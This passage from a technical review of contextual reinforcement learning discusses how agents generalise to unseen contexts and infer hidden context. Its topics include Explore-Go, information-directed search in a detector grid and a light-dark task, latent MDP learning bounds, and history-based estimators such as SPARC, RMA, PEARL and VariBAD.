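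In the forest example, suppose the agent moves to a region where the targets are never at the forest's edge. Searching the edge first takes 60.5 looks on average, compared with 50.5 for the sweep and 40.5 for an agent that knows to avoid the edge. More training scenes from the first region wouldn't help, and a better memory would only guide the agent to the edge more reliably. Lundin's results therefore support using spatial memory to learn one generator's patterns from fewer scenes, but they don't show how well the agent would search real terrain.

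### Getting more practice from the same contexts

A developer who cannot obtain more training contexts may still be able to make better use of the existing ones. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, proposed a method called Explore-Go, which changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
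2. For k steps, follow a separate exploration policy that ignores the reward and seeks out new parts of the environment.
3. Clear the main agent's memory and treat the current state as the start of its episode.
4. Let the main agent act from there, and train it only on these later steps.

In testing, the agent starts the task immediately. This differs from ExpGen, the method from the image-guessing section that explores during the test itself.

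Their search experiment used ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent sees first-person images and has to find a green vest in a labyrinth within 525 steps. The context is the vest's position and the agent's starting position and direction. Each agent trained on ten contexts, with the vest in one of four positions. The test used 14 vest positions. Because the agent cannot move the vest, exploration during training could not have produced an episode with the vest in a new place. Weltevrede and colleagues call such a context unreachable.

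The experiment compared recurrent agents trained with and without Explore-Go, using 20 random seeds to measure variation between runs. The exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps. Both versions performed about equally well in training, but the Explore-Go version did significantly better in the unreachable contexts. Exploration steps counted towards the training budget, so the Explore-Go agent learned from fewer steps.

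The labyrinth stayed the same throughout, so this tested new target positions in a familiar place. Explore-Go added starting points to training but no new vest positions, so an agent that had learned to check only the four training positions would have got no direct evidence from it that the vest could be elsewhere. The improvement more likely came from practice in navigating and recognising the vest from more parts of the labyrinth.

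### Why irrelevant states could help

Weltevrede and colleagues explain the improvement as a form of data augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. Shifting or recolouring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the fact that it shows a cat, so a network that trains on the altered copies becomes less likely to rely on position or colour.

They illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, the colour predicts the correct action perfectly. For example, the correct action might always be "down" when the background is blue, so an agent can succeed in training by using the colour and ignoring its position. Standard PPO learned all four training contexts but did not reliably reach the centre when the background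 was white.

The agent can also walk from one arm to the next, so each colour can occur with every arm. The best routes contain only four of the 16 possible pairings of arm and colour, but Explore-Go can start the agent in any of them. Across all 16, colour does not predict the correct action, and position is the only useful clue. The Explore-Go agent learned more slowly but did significantly better on the white background. It did not need the additional states to solve the training task, but they removed the misleading correlation between colour and action.

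An agent that sees more states also needs to learn accurate values for them. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state. If an exploring agent passes through a state once and then keeps exploring, it doesn't observe what its normal policy would have achieved from there, and the estimate may be poor. Explore-Go lets the main agent continue from the new state, so it can learn what its own actions lead to.

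Tests in Four Rooms support this part of the explanation. Four Rooms is a grid world in which the agent sees the whole layout and has to reach a goal through doorways. The agents trained on 200 contexts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. A method that kept exploring throughout training visited more combinations of states and actions than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in the test. Adding the exploration steps to Explore-Go's training data also worsened its value estimates and test performance. These experiments don't fully separate the effect of variety from that of accuracy, a limitation noted in the paper, and most of the paper's tasks involve reaching a particular state.

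### More contexts, more states or more networks

A follow-up, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025), studies distillation, in which new networks learn to copy a trained policy. One of its tasks can be used to measure the effect of adding contexts cleanly. A robot arm has to reach a goal, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that goal. Training uses a few evenly spaced shoulder positions, and the test allows any position. The table gives the average return over 20 seeds. Where there are several networks, the policy averages their outputs.

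| Shoulder positions in training | Networks | Return in training | Return in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

Training returns are almost identical in every row, so they don't predict how well the policies will do in the test. Increasing the number of positions from four to eight helped more than using 100 networks instead of one.

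Their theory gives an upper limit on how far the copied policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ a · (b · κ + c/√N)

N is the number of networks, and a, b and c depend on the task and the networks. The term κ measures how far a test position can be from the nearest training position. For m evenly spaced positions on a circle, κ = 2 sin(90°/m), which is 1.41 for two positions, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight. More networks reduce only the second term, so in this bound even a very large ensemble cannot make up for badly spaced training contexts. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that acts optimally in training. The bound limits the shortfall but does not predict its size.

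A second version of the task also varied the arm's initial pose. A single network's test score rose from 0.39 when it copied only the teacher's ordinary runs to 0.49 when it also copied runs from random poses in the same four contexts. More states helped without additional contexts, which agrees with the explanation of Explore-Go.

The follow-up returned to Four Rooms with a teacher trained by PPO and Explore-Go, which averaged 0.92 in training contexts and 0.74 in test contexts. Averaging ten networks that copied the teacher from Explore-Go's varied starting points gave significantly better test results than the teacher, but required about 12% more steps in the environment. In LEEP, averaging had done worse than taking the maximum, probably because LEEP's policies trained on different contexts and their disagreements carried information, whereas these ten networks all copied one teacher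 and differed mostly in their errors.

Performance also depended on what the networks were trained to imitate. In one dataset, half the steps came from a policy that only explored. Networks trained on the teacher's action probabilities benefited from the variety of states, because the teacher could provide sensible probabilities wherever the exploring policy had gone. Networks trained on the recorded actions did considerably worse, since half of those actions were aimless exploration.

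## Paying to find out which context holds: the detector grid and the light-dark task

In the examples so far, the agent got evidence about the context without taking any action solely for that purpose. The mat lay in the hall, and the looks and guesses that failed were attempts to complete the task. Sometimes, though, an agent has to spend time or energy on an action whose only use is to reveal the context. C-IDS, an algorithm by Shi and colleagues, plans for such cases. It starts with a finite list of contexts and a complete model of each, so the agent only has to find out which one it is in.

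### A robot between a target and a detector

The introductory example is a robot on a line of seven cells. In one context, a valuable target is at the left end and a detector that penalises the robot is on the right, and in the other the sides are reversed. The robot can move to a neighbouring cell or use a sensor that indicates which side the detector is on. The best plan starts with using the sensor, even though doing so earns no reward.

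We can see why with some illustrative numbers. The robot starts in the middle cell, three moves from either end, and the two contexts are equally likely. It gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 10 for being detected. It also loses 1 point for each move and 2 for each sensor reading, which is right nine times in ten. The episode ends when the robot reaches an end or gives up, and the robot never sees its score. Walking to an end without sensing earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 3 = −3 points on average, so giving up is better. Taking one reading and following it earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 3 − 2 = 3 points.

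### The price of a bit

C-IDS adds a bonus for information to the return. It measures uncertainty about the context C by its entropy:

H(C) = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

With two contexts, the entropy is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at odds of nine to one, and 0 when the agent is certain. Let Y be everything the agent does and observes in an episode. The mutual information between C and Y is the average amount by which Y reduces the uncertainty:

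I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

One reading in the grid therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. C-IDS looks for the policy π that maximises

V̄(π) + τ · I(C; Y)

where V̄(π) is the expected return, averaged over the contexts according to the agent's current belief. The number τ is the price of information, in units of return per bit.

| Plan in the detector grid | Average return | Information (bits) |
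|---|---|---|
| Walk to an end without sensing | −3 | 0 |
| Give up at once | 0 | 0 |
| Sense once, then follow the reading | 3 | 0.53 |
| Sense until one side is two readings ahead, then follow the majority | 1.9 | 0.90 |

The last plan gains an extra 0.37 bits but loses 1.1 units of return, or about 3 units per bit. If τ is below 3, the robot senses once, as it would without a bonus. Above 3, it keeps sensing and its average return falls. The bonus is also the same whether a reading arrives in time to change the robot's direction or just before a step the robot will take anyway.

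### The loop and the regret bound

C-IDS repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current belief about the context, which is uniform at first.
2. In a simulator that draws contexts from this belief, train a policy to maximise the objective.
3. Run the policy for one episode in the real environment.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using everything observed in the episode.

Shi and colleagues analyse the loop through its regret, the return lost over K episodes compared with an agent that knows the context from the start. The agent gives up part of this return deliberately to gain information. Δ is the return a policy gives up in one episode, relative to the policy with the highest expected return under the current belief. The linear information ratio, Δ/I, is the return given up per bit of information gained.

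The agent gives up at most τ in expected return per bit of information it gains. Maximising the objective is the same as maximising τI − Δ, and the policy with the highest expected return has Δ = 0, so it scores at least 0. The chosen policy must score at least as high, so Δ ≤ τI. Over all episodes, the agent can gain no more information about the context than it lacked at the start, which is at most log₂ N bits for N contexts. It therefore gives up at most τ log₂ N in total, however many episodes it runs.

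The rest of the regret comes from not yet knowing the context and from chance. To bound it, the proof assumes that every episode removes at least a share η of the remaining uncertainty. The regret then grows no faster than

T · R_max · √(K log N / η)

up to a constant, where T is the number of steps per episode and R_max is the largest reward in one step. Since this grows with the square root of K, the average regret per episode falls towards zero.

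Finite numbers of contexts and episodes don't guarantee a positive η, although Shi and colleagues argue that they do. If the grid's sensor is right only seven times in ten, sensing once and following the reading earns −1 on average. With τ = 2.5, the bonus adds 0.3, so the robot gives up at once, learns nothing and does the same in the next episode. If the context never changes, the robot earns 7 less per episode than one that knows the context, and the average regret doesn't fall. With a much larger τ, the robot would use the sensor.

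The example also depends on how long a context lasts. The problem statement draws a new context for each episode, while the regret analysis keeps one context throughout. If the context is redrawn each time, what the robot learns about it is useless after the episode, and V̄ already includes any benefit within the episode. If the context persists, the information also helps in later episodes. V̄ omits this later benefit because it covers only one episode, but the bonus can stand in for it. A bonus is therefore better justified in the setting of the regret analysis.

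### Light and dark

The experiment uses a continuous version of the light-dark task, a standard test of whether a planner will take a detour to get better observations. The agent starts near 0 on a line and has 20 steps. The light side, which contains the reward region, is on the right in one context and on the left in the other. The agent gains 1 for each step in the reward region and loses 1 for each step in the penalty region on the dark side. It can move left, move right or stop to measure its position. The measurement error has a variance of 1 in the light and 8 in the dark, so the agent can tell light from dark by how much its readings scatter.

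An agent that knew its exact position could identify the side correctly about 73% of the time from one reading and about 92% from four. But stopping to measure takes time it could spend walking to the reward. Under the policy that C-IDS learned, the agent moves right at first in both contexts and takes readings there. If the readings indicate that it is in the dark, the agent turns back.

Shi and colleagues compared C-IDS with two methods that treat the context as part of the hidden state. RDPG-RNN trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, and POMCP plans by searching a tree of simulated futures. Each algorithm was trained for 10,000 episodes and tested on 200.

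| Algorithm | Average return | Uncertainty left about the context (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| C-IDS | 10.57 | 0.02 |
| RDPG-RNN | −3.57 | 0.16 |
| POMCP | −6.50 | 1.00 |

C-IDS also learned faster, and most of the drop in its regret came in the first 2,000 episodes. When the researchers increased the difference in noise between light and dark, the context became easier to identify and returns rose. They describe the returns as near-optimal but don't report the return of an optimal policy.

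The information bonus is unlikely to explain the large gap in returns. With τ = 0.2 and two contexts, the bonus is worth at most 0.2, while C-IDS beat the other methods by 14 and 17. A policy that maximised return alone would have done at least as well as C-IDS, so the other two methods must have failed to find a good policy for the return itself. RDPG-RNN's readings contained most of the information it needed, leaving only 0.16 bits of uncertainty, but its policy still moved left in both contexts.

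The training procedure also rewards more than information about the context. To make the optimisation easier, Shi and colleagues add an entropy term for contexts and trajectories together. Part of this term cancels the penalty for remaining uncertainty about the context, and the update actually maximises

V̄(π) + τ · H(Y), where H(Y) = I(C; Y) + H(Y | C)

The last term is the unpredictability of the agent's actions and readings when the context is known, so varied movement and noisy measurements earn a bonus even if they reveal nothing about the context. This bonus can be much larger than 0.2 and may have helped the network explore during training, as similar entropy bonuses do elsewhere in reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that C-IDS can learn to identify the context and use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding information about the context.

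### When a planner needs a bonus

The objection of Shi and colleagues to putting the context into the state applies only to approximate solvers, since an exact planner needs no bonus. As Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, set out, the value of a belief b with d steps left is

V_d(b) = max_a { r(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V_{d−1}(b′) }

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The value of an action thus includes the value of the better decisions that its observations make possible. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that, before subtracting the cost of getting it, information never has negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have done.

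Approximate planners may leave this value out. A common approximation, QMDP, assumes the agent will know the full state after its next action. In the detector grid, the two ends are on average three moves from any inner cell, so a robot that knew the context would expect to earn 10 − 3 = 7. QMDP therefore values a sensor reading at 7 − 2 = 5 and a move between inner cells at 7 − 1 = 6. The robot moves, still doesn't know the context, and repeats the calculation. It walks back and forth until time runs out.

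Adding a bonus of 2.5 per bit raises the value of sensing to 6.3, so the robot takes a reading. It then earns about 1.4 on average, less than the optimal 3, because it takes another reading next to the end when it should go in. An exact planner with the same bonus would still earn 3.

Continuous observations can cause more sophisticated planners to make the same mistake. A tree search groups simulated futures that produced the same observations, and each group represents what the agent would still be unsure about. When observations are continuous, no two simulated readings are exactly alike, so each group contains a single state. *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019) explains that the planner then acts as though one more step would remove all uncertainty. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*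 (2017) proves that a modified version of POMCP converges to the QMDP values in this case. This may be why the POMCP agent in the C-IDS experiment always moved right and learned nothing about its context.

Methods with better approximations can solve light-dark tasks without an information bonus. In *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), the best planners went to the light to find out where they were, then to the goal, while POMCP and QMDP did poorly. The learned policy in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) also went to the light before the goal. Comparing C-IDS with methods like these would have been a harder test.

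A bonus can also waste computation. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, note that the computation needed for common entropy estimates grows with the square of the number of simulated states, and developed a way to update the estimates with orders of magnitude less computation. Laouar and colleagues point out that entropy is a poor measure of usefulness, because the best action may be the same under two very different beliefs. Their planner ignores observations wherever using them would improve the value by less than a chosen percentage. This leaves more time to look further ahead, and the planner outperformed others on several benchmarks.

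C-IDS avoids some useless information by requiring that the contexts on its list need different policies. If the best policy for each of two contexts is nearly optimal in the other, the designer can merge the two contexts. The agent may still give up reward to become more certain than its decision requires, as the grid robot does when τ is above 3.

### Contexts missing from the list

As in the two-room search, an agent can't identify a context it considers impossible. If the grid has a detector at both ends and the sensor points left or right at random, then after one reading the robot still puts probability 0.9 on one of its two known contexts and walks into a detector.

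C-IDS also needs a starting probability for each context. Bovy and colleagues avoid this by optimising for the worst context on the list. Under this objective, acting at random can help. If the target is in one of two boxes and the agent may open only one, always opening the same box fails completely in one context, while tossing a coin succeeds half the time in both. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* proves that, for n contexts, the agent never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies. The approach still covers only the contexts on the list.

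### Learning the models as well

The problem becomes much harder when the agent has to learn the model of each context from episodes that don't reveal which context produced them. Theorists study this with latent Markov decision processes, in which, as in the website example of Hallak and colleagues, only the context is hidden. In Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least proportional to

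(SA/M)^M / ε²

where S, A and M are the numbers of states, actions and contexts, and ε is the acceptable loss of return. If SA = 100, the factor (SA/M)^M is 2,500 for two contexts, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. Contextual POMDPs include latent MDPs as a special case, so the worst case for them is at least as bad.

The proof uses a problem like a combination lock, in which only one sequence of M actions earns the reward, and only in one context. While the context is hidden, every wrong sequence looks the same, so the agent can't tell whether its first few actions were right. An agent usually gets more clues in real search problems. Kwon and colleagues identify conditions under which the number of episodes needn't grow exponentially with the number of contexts.

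One solution is to reveal the context after each episode. The agent still has to act without knowing it, but can assign the data to the right model afterwards. This is easy in a simulator, where the context of each generated episode is available. In tests with seven contexts, 15 states and three actions, the algorithm found the optimal policy when the contexts were revealed. When it had to infer them, it still found the optimal policy if it started from a good model, but got stuck on a worse one if it started from a poor model. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) later showed that, with contexts revealed afterwards, the regret bound needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of an episode.

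Without such help, the contexts must differ enough for the agent to tell them apart. Kwon and colleagues assume that every action in every state has noticeably different outcomes in any two contexts. They also need either a good initial model or short sequences of actions whose results distinguish the contexts, together with a known way to reach every state. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, worked out how long the episodes must be. If the outcome probabilities differ by at least δ (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event), efficient learning in general requires a length of about

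log(M/ε) / δ²

and a slightly greater length is sufficient. This is roughly the time needed to identify the context from the history. Halving δ makes the required episodes four times as long, whereas the earlier guarantee made them about 16 times as long.

The detector grid fails this condition because moves have the same result in both contexts and only the sensor distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues also study weaker conditions, including one in which the contexts only need to differ under an optimal policy. An optimal policy for the grid would reveal the difference because it uses the sensor, but the learner has to discover that policy first. Chen and colleagues need further assumptions to guarantee efficient learning in this case.

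*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm that needs no such conditions and does not require a number of episodes exponential in their length. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data, looks for a policy on which two of them make different predictions, and collects new episodes by combining that policy with earlier ones. It stops when the remaining models agree closely enough. The number of episodes is still exponential in the number of contexts, as the lower bound requires. "Tractable" means that it is polynomial when the number of contexts is fixed, and even for two contexts the guaranteed upper bound grows with at least the 18th power of the number of states. The algorithm may need far fewer episodes in practice, but the upper bound is too large to show that it would be usable.

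An agent that has the models in advance, as C-IDS does, doesn't have to learn them but still has to identify which one applies. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) assume that a long training phase has recovered every task's model perfectly and that the agent then faces one unknown task over many episodes. If they further assume only that, for each pair of tasks, some action in some state distinguishes the two, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Under stronger assumptions about how easily the agent can identify a task, the regret can grow more slowly.

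## Driving unfamiliar cars: learning to infer the context from recent history

C-IDS could update its belief by Bayes' rule because it had a complete model of every context, but such models are usually unavailable. A person driving a hired car doesn't have one either, but learns within a few corners how heavy the car feels and how well it brakes. A neural network can learn to make similar estimates from recent observations and actions, and a policy can then act on them.

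*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, called SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) and tested in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. A single policy drove about 100 car models it had never driven in training. Racing is a control task, not a search task, but it suits the study of context inference because the simulator specifies every car exactly and the researchers chose the held-out cars by a fixed rule.

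### An expert that knows the car and an adapter that doesn't

SPARC trains two policies at once. One of them, the expert, receives the current observation o and the true context c, a list of features such as the car's mass, length and engine type. A context encoder ψ compresses this list into 64 numbers, z = ψ(c), and the expert's remaining layers turn o and z into an action. The true context is privileged information, meaning that it is available only during training.

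The adapter receives the observation and a history h, the last 50 pairs of observations and actions. A network φ turns the history into an estimate of z, and training reduces the squared error

‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖²

The adapter's other layers are copies of the expert's, so it acts as the expert would if the estimate were correct. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training car, let the adapter drive it, and store what happens together with the true context.
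2. Improve the expert on the stored data by reinforcement learning.
3. Move the adapter's estimates closer to the expert's encodings.
4. Copy the expert's other layers into the adapter.

In the test, only the adapter drives.

SPARC simplifies Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method developed for a four-legged robot. The robot cannot measure the friction of the ground or the load on its back, but both affect how its legs respond to commands. RMA trains in two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the policy practises for 1.2 billion steps while an encoder compresses 17 true physical quantities into eight numbers. The second phase freezes this policy and trains an estimator to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions.

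During the second phase, the robot walks using the estimator's guesses, which are poor at first. If it used the true values, the estimator would train only on histories of smooth walking, without the stumbles that its errors cause. In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true encoding and 62.4% for one trained by domain randomisation alone. The real robot crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs. In one analysed run, the estimate changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the ground was slippery.

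Later versions of RMA control two-legged robots, arms and hands, according to *DexFormer* (2026). DexFormer trains one policy across many randomised hand shapes to act directly on the history, without a separate estimator.

In single-phase training, the adapter's target changes as the encoder learns, but nobody has to choose which version of the expert to freeze. Grooten and colleagues suspect that an estimator fitted to one frozen encoder can overfit to it. They also present single-phase training as suitable for continued learning on a deployed device. However, the training error includes ψ(c), so the device would need a way to obtain the true context.

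### Results on unfamiliar cars

Grooten and colleagues gave each of the game's roughly 500 cars an anomaly score based on its features. They trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the most unusual 20%, which include a tiny racing kart and a heavy pickup truck. This split is a harder test than a random one because the held-out cars tend to lie at the edges of the range.

The table shows the share of held-out cars in which each policy finished a lap, followed by the policy's average lap time divided by the average for the game's built-in driver. A car that doesn't finish counts as a ratio of 2. The figures are averages over three training runs.

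| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.1%, 1.064 | 81.9%, 1.175 | 100%, 0.956 |
| History as a direct input | 92.6%, 1.083 | 86.7%, 1.120 | 99.3%, 0.955 |
| RMA | 97.1%, 1.056 | 78.0%, 1.300 | 100%, 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1%, 1.049 | 89.0%, 1.120 | 100%, 0.963 |
| True context, no history | 90.9%, 1.135 | 89.6%, 1.118 | 85.3%, 1.135 |

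Among the policies without the true context, SPARC finished the first two tracks with the most cars. On the short, partly dirt Rallycross track, nearly every car finished even without any special method, and SPARC was slightly slower than the two simplest policies.

SPARC's advantage is in reliability more than speed. Without the penalty for unfinished laps, the policy that takes history as a direct input was on average about 2% faster than SPARC on all three tracks. This may be partly because that policy's average leaves out difficult cars that only SPARC could control.

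In a more controlled test, the researchers varied the engine power and mass of one car between 75% and 125% of normal in training, and between 50% and 150% in the test. Outside the training range, SPARC finished 99.9% of laps and RMA 99.2%. RMA failed mostly with light, powerful cars. Results were less consistent for simulated walking and running robots in unfamiliar winds. SPARC scored 11% higher than RMA on one robot, but on the other two its lead over the best alternative was small or absent.

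### Why the true context didn't always help

The policy with the true context had the best lap-time ratio on all three tracks with familiar cars, but it did worse than SPARC on two of the three with unfamiliar cars. Grooten and colleagues suggest that a history supplies information missing from a single observation. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the policy with the true context had no history. Testing a policy with both the true context and a history would separate the two effects.

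Another possible explanation is that an unusual car's features produce an encoding that the policy's later layers were not trained on. SPARC's estimate comes from how the car behaves, and may stay closer to the encodings used in training.

A March 2025 update to the game's physics provided a further test. On unfamiliar cars at Grand Valley, SPARC's completion rate fell only from 98.1% to 97.1%, while RMA's fell from 95.2% to 81.6% and the rate for the policy that took history as a direct input fell from 94.2% to 72.8%. But the policy with the true context also lost little, falling from 93.2% to 91.3%, and on familiar cars it slowed down less than SPARC did, even though its context described the car and not the new physics. SPARC may therefore have held up because training with the true context produced better driving in general, rather than because it inferred the change.

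### Earlier methods: implicit memory and explicit beliefs

Context inference can also work without privileged information. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network that receives its previous action and reward along with each observation. The network keeps its memory across several episodes in the same environment and is trained to maximize the total reward over all of them. Remembering what distinguishes one environment from another increases that total, so the network learns to infer the context without a separate estimator. In one experiment, the agent searches a maze for a target and does best by exploring efficiently in the first episode, then returning directly to the target in the next.

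Duan and colleagues also tested the method on choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, it matched algorithms designed for the problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 439, compared with 464 for the best of those algorithms. The same network reached the higher score when it was trained to copy that algorithm, so its performance was limited by the reinforcement learning, not by its memory.

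Another approach represents uncertainty explicitly. PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced, describes the task by a hidden variable z. Each observed transition n contributes a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over z, and PEARL multiplies them:

q(z | h) ∝ Π_n N(z; μ_n, σ_n²)

Multiplying Gaussians adds their inverse variances, so four equally informative transitions give a distribution with half the standard deviation that one would give. The agent draws one value of z from this distribution, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and then updates the distribution. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods, largely because its policy could learn from stored experience.

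Acting on one guess at a time can make a search inefficient. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a hidden goal in a small grid. An agent that samples guesses walks to one possible goal, then to another, and often crosses cells it has already ruled out. The optimal agent sweeps through the remaining cells. From the second episode on, it performs as well as an agent that knows the goal, while the sampling agent takes six episodes to reach that level.

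VariBAD gives the policy both the mean and the variance of the estimate, so it can learn to act differently when it is uncertain. A recurrent encoder produces both and learns by predicting all the states and rewards of an episode, including future ones. In the grid, by the third episode, VariBAD performed as well as the agent that knows the goal. On simulated running tasks, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did not do well until the third.

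### Inference inside a learned world model

DALI, the method of Röder and colleagues, learns a context vector by predicting the next observation and adds it to DreamerV3. DreamerV3 learns a simulator of its environment, called a world model, and trains its policy on simulated episodes. The context vector gives the world model a separate summary of quantities such as gravity, which its general memory might otherwise lose among other details.

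The 96.4% improvement reported earlier came from a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation test included gravity as low as 0.98 and strings as short as 0.03. Success within the training range scored above 0.9. In the extrapolation test, DALI scored 0.27 from camera images and domain randomisation scored about 0.14, so both agents usually failed despite the large relative gain. With direct measurements instead of images, DALI scored 0.37, compared with 0.23 and 0.28 for two versions that received the true context.

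In a walking task with a less extreme test range, DALI improved on domain randomisation by only 4% when using direct measurements. When using images, DALI scored 0.76, while a version given the true context scored 0.78.

Röder and colleagues also changed one number in the context vector and had the world model predict the result. In the prediction, the ball swung faster and on a shorter string, so this number combined gravity and string length. Such a mixture is expected from observing a pendulum, because the timing of small swings depends only on the ratio of string length to gravity.

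### When the controls may be reversed

Heavier and lighter cars need similar driving, so a compromise between them can work. Compromises fail when the context reverses the effect of an action. Suppose an action a moves an object by s·a, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent wants to move it by x. If the agent doesn't know s, its average squared error is

½(a − x)² + ½(−a − x)² = a² + x²

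The best single action is a = 0, which achieves nothing. With s known, the correct action is a = s·x.

This solution multiplies the context by the desired movement, whereas a standard network layer adds weighted inputs and has to construct the product indirectly. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are weights for other networks. It generates a small set of weights from the inferred context, and the policy, the value estimator and a model of the dynamics all share them. The hypernetwork is trained only on errors in predicting the next state.

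They built a benchmark that includes reversed controls, swapped controls and ordinary physical changes. Each agent trained on 20 contexts per task. Across training and new contexts combined, the method scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and domain randomisation scored 0.52. Most of the difference came from contexts that require incompatible responses, where the method scored 0.80 and domain randomisation 0.41. Where one policy could suit all contexts, the scores were 0.76 and 0.71, and in one walking task domain randomisation was sufficient.

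On held-out contexts, the method beat domain randomisation by 58.1% on average. It also beat a policy given the true context as an ordinary extra input by 11.5%, but beat one given the true context through hypernetworks by only 4.6%, so how a policy uses the context accounts for part of the improvement. A PEARL-style version scored 0.74 and a large recurrent agent 0.73, so other forms of inference could also handle many of the reversals. Benad and colleagues caution that errors in the dynamics model can spread to the context estimate, and that the approach may work less well when the context changes the rewards.

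### Identifying the context and knowing enough to act

An estimator doesn't need to recover every fact about the context. When Kumar and colleagues predicted the robot's 17 physical quantities instead of the eight-number encoding, the success rate fell from 73.5% to 56.5%. Different combinations of quantities can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so an estimator can't always distinguish them from the history alone. The policy doesn't need it to if the combinations call for the same action.

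Benad and colleagues found a similar pattern. The context vectors from their best method contained less information about the true context than those from simpler versions, but led to higher returns. In one task, the vectors clearly separated normal from reversed controls but did not clearly separate different masses, which mattered less for choosing an action. Biedenkapp describes related work by Ndir and colleagues, whose estimator learns only the factors relevant to the states the current policy will visit.

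Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, give the distinction a formal definition. Let C be the context, O the part of the history that the estimator reads, and Z the estimator's output. Z is sufficient for identification if it keeps all the information about C that O contains:

I(C; Z) = I(C; O)

Under the weaker of the paper's two definitions, Z is sufficient for control if the best policy with access to Z achieves as much reward as the best policy with access to C.

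An estimator can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, and the context determines which is right. If a clue points to the correct context 90% of the time, an estimator that relays the clue loses no information, but a policy that follows the clue earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for a policy given the true context.

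Gu and colleagues divide the information that fails to reach the policy into two parts:

I(C; τ) − I(C; Z) = [I(C; τ) − I(C; O)] + [I(C; O) − I(C; Z)]

Here τ is the whole episode. The first bracket is the loss from reading only part of it, and the second is the loss from compressing that part. If there are N contexts and the best guess from O is wrong with probability at most δ, the first loss is no more than

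h(δ) + δ log₂(N − 1) bits

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. With 400 equally likely cars and a 5% error rate, that is 0.72 bits out of the 8.64 needed to identify a car. This gives designers a way to check whether a window is long enough. Grooten and colleagues chose theirs by experiment, and in the wind tests 50 steps worked better than shorter or longer histories.

Gu and colleagues also state that the policy can reach the optimal return whenever the total loss is zero. Their example with the clue contradicts this. In it, the estimator passes on everything the episode reveals, so both brackets are zero, but the return is still below the optimum. The formula measures how well an agent uses the evidence in its history and doesn't account for evidence the agent never gathered.

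### Histories without evidence

Driving a car down a long straight reveals little about its grip in corners. If the policy's normal behaviour doesn't expose a feature of the context, a better estimator cannot recover it.

Training with privileged information can make this worse. In the detector grid of the previous section, an expert that knows where the detector is walks straight to the target and never uses the sensor. An adapter that copies the expert's decision layers gets no practice in using the sensor either, and its history contains no evidence about which side is safe. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then the mean of the possible encodings:

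φ(h) = E[ψ(C) | h]

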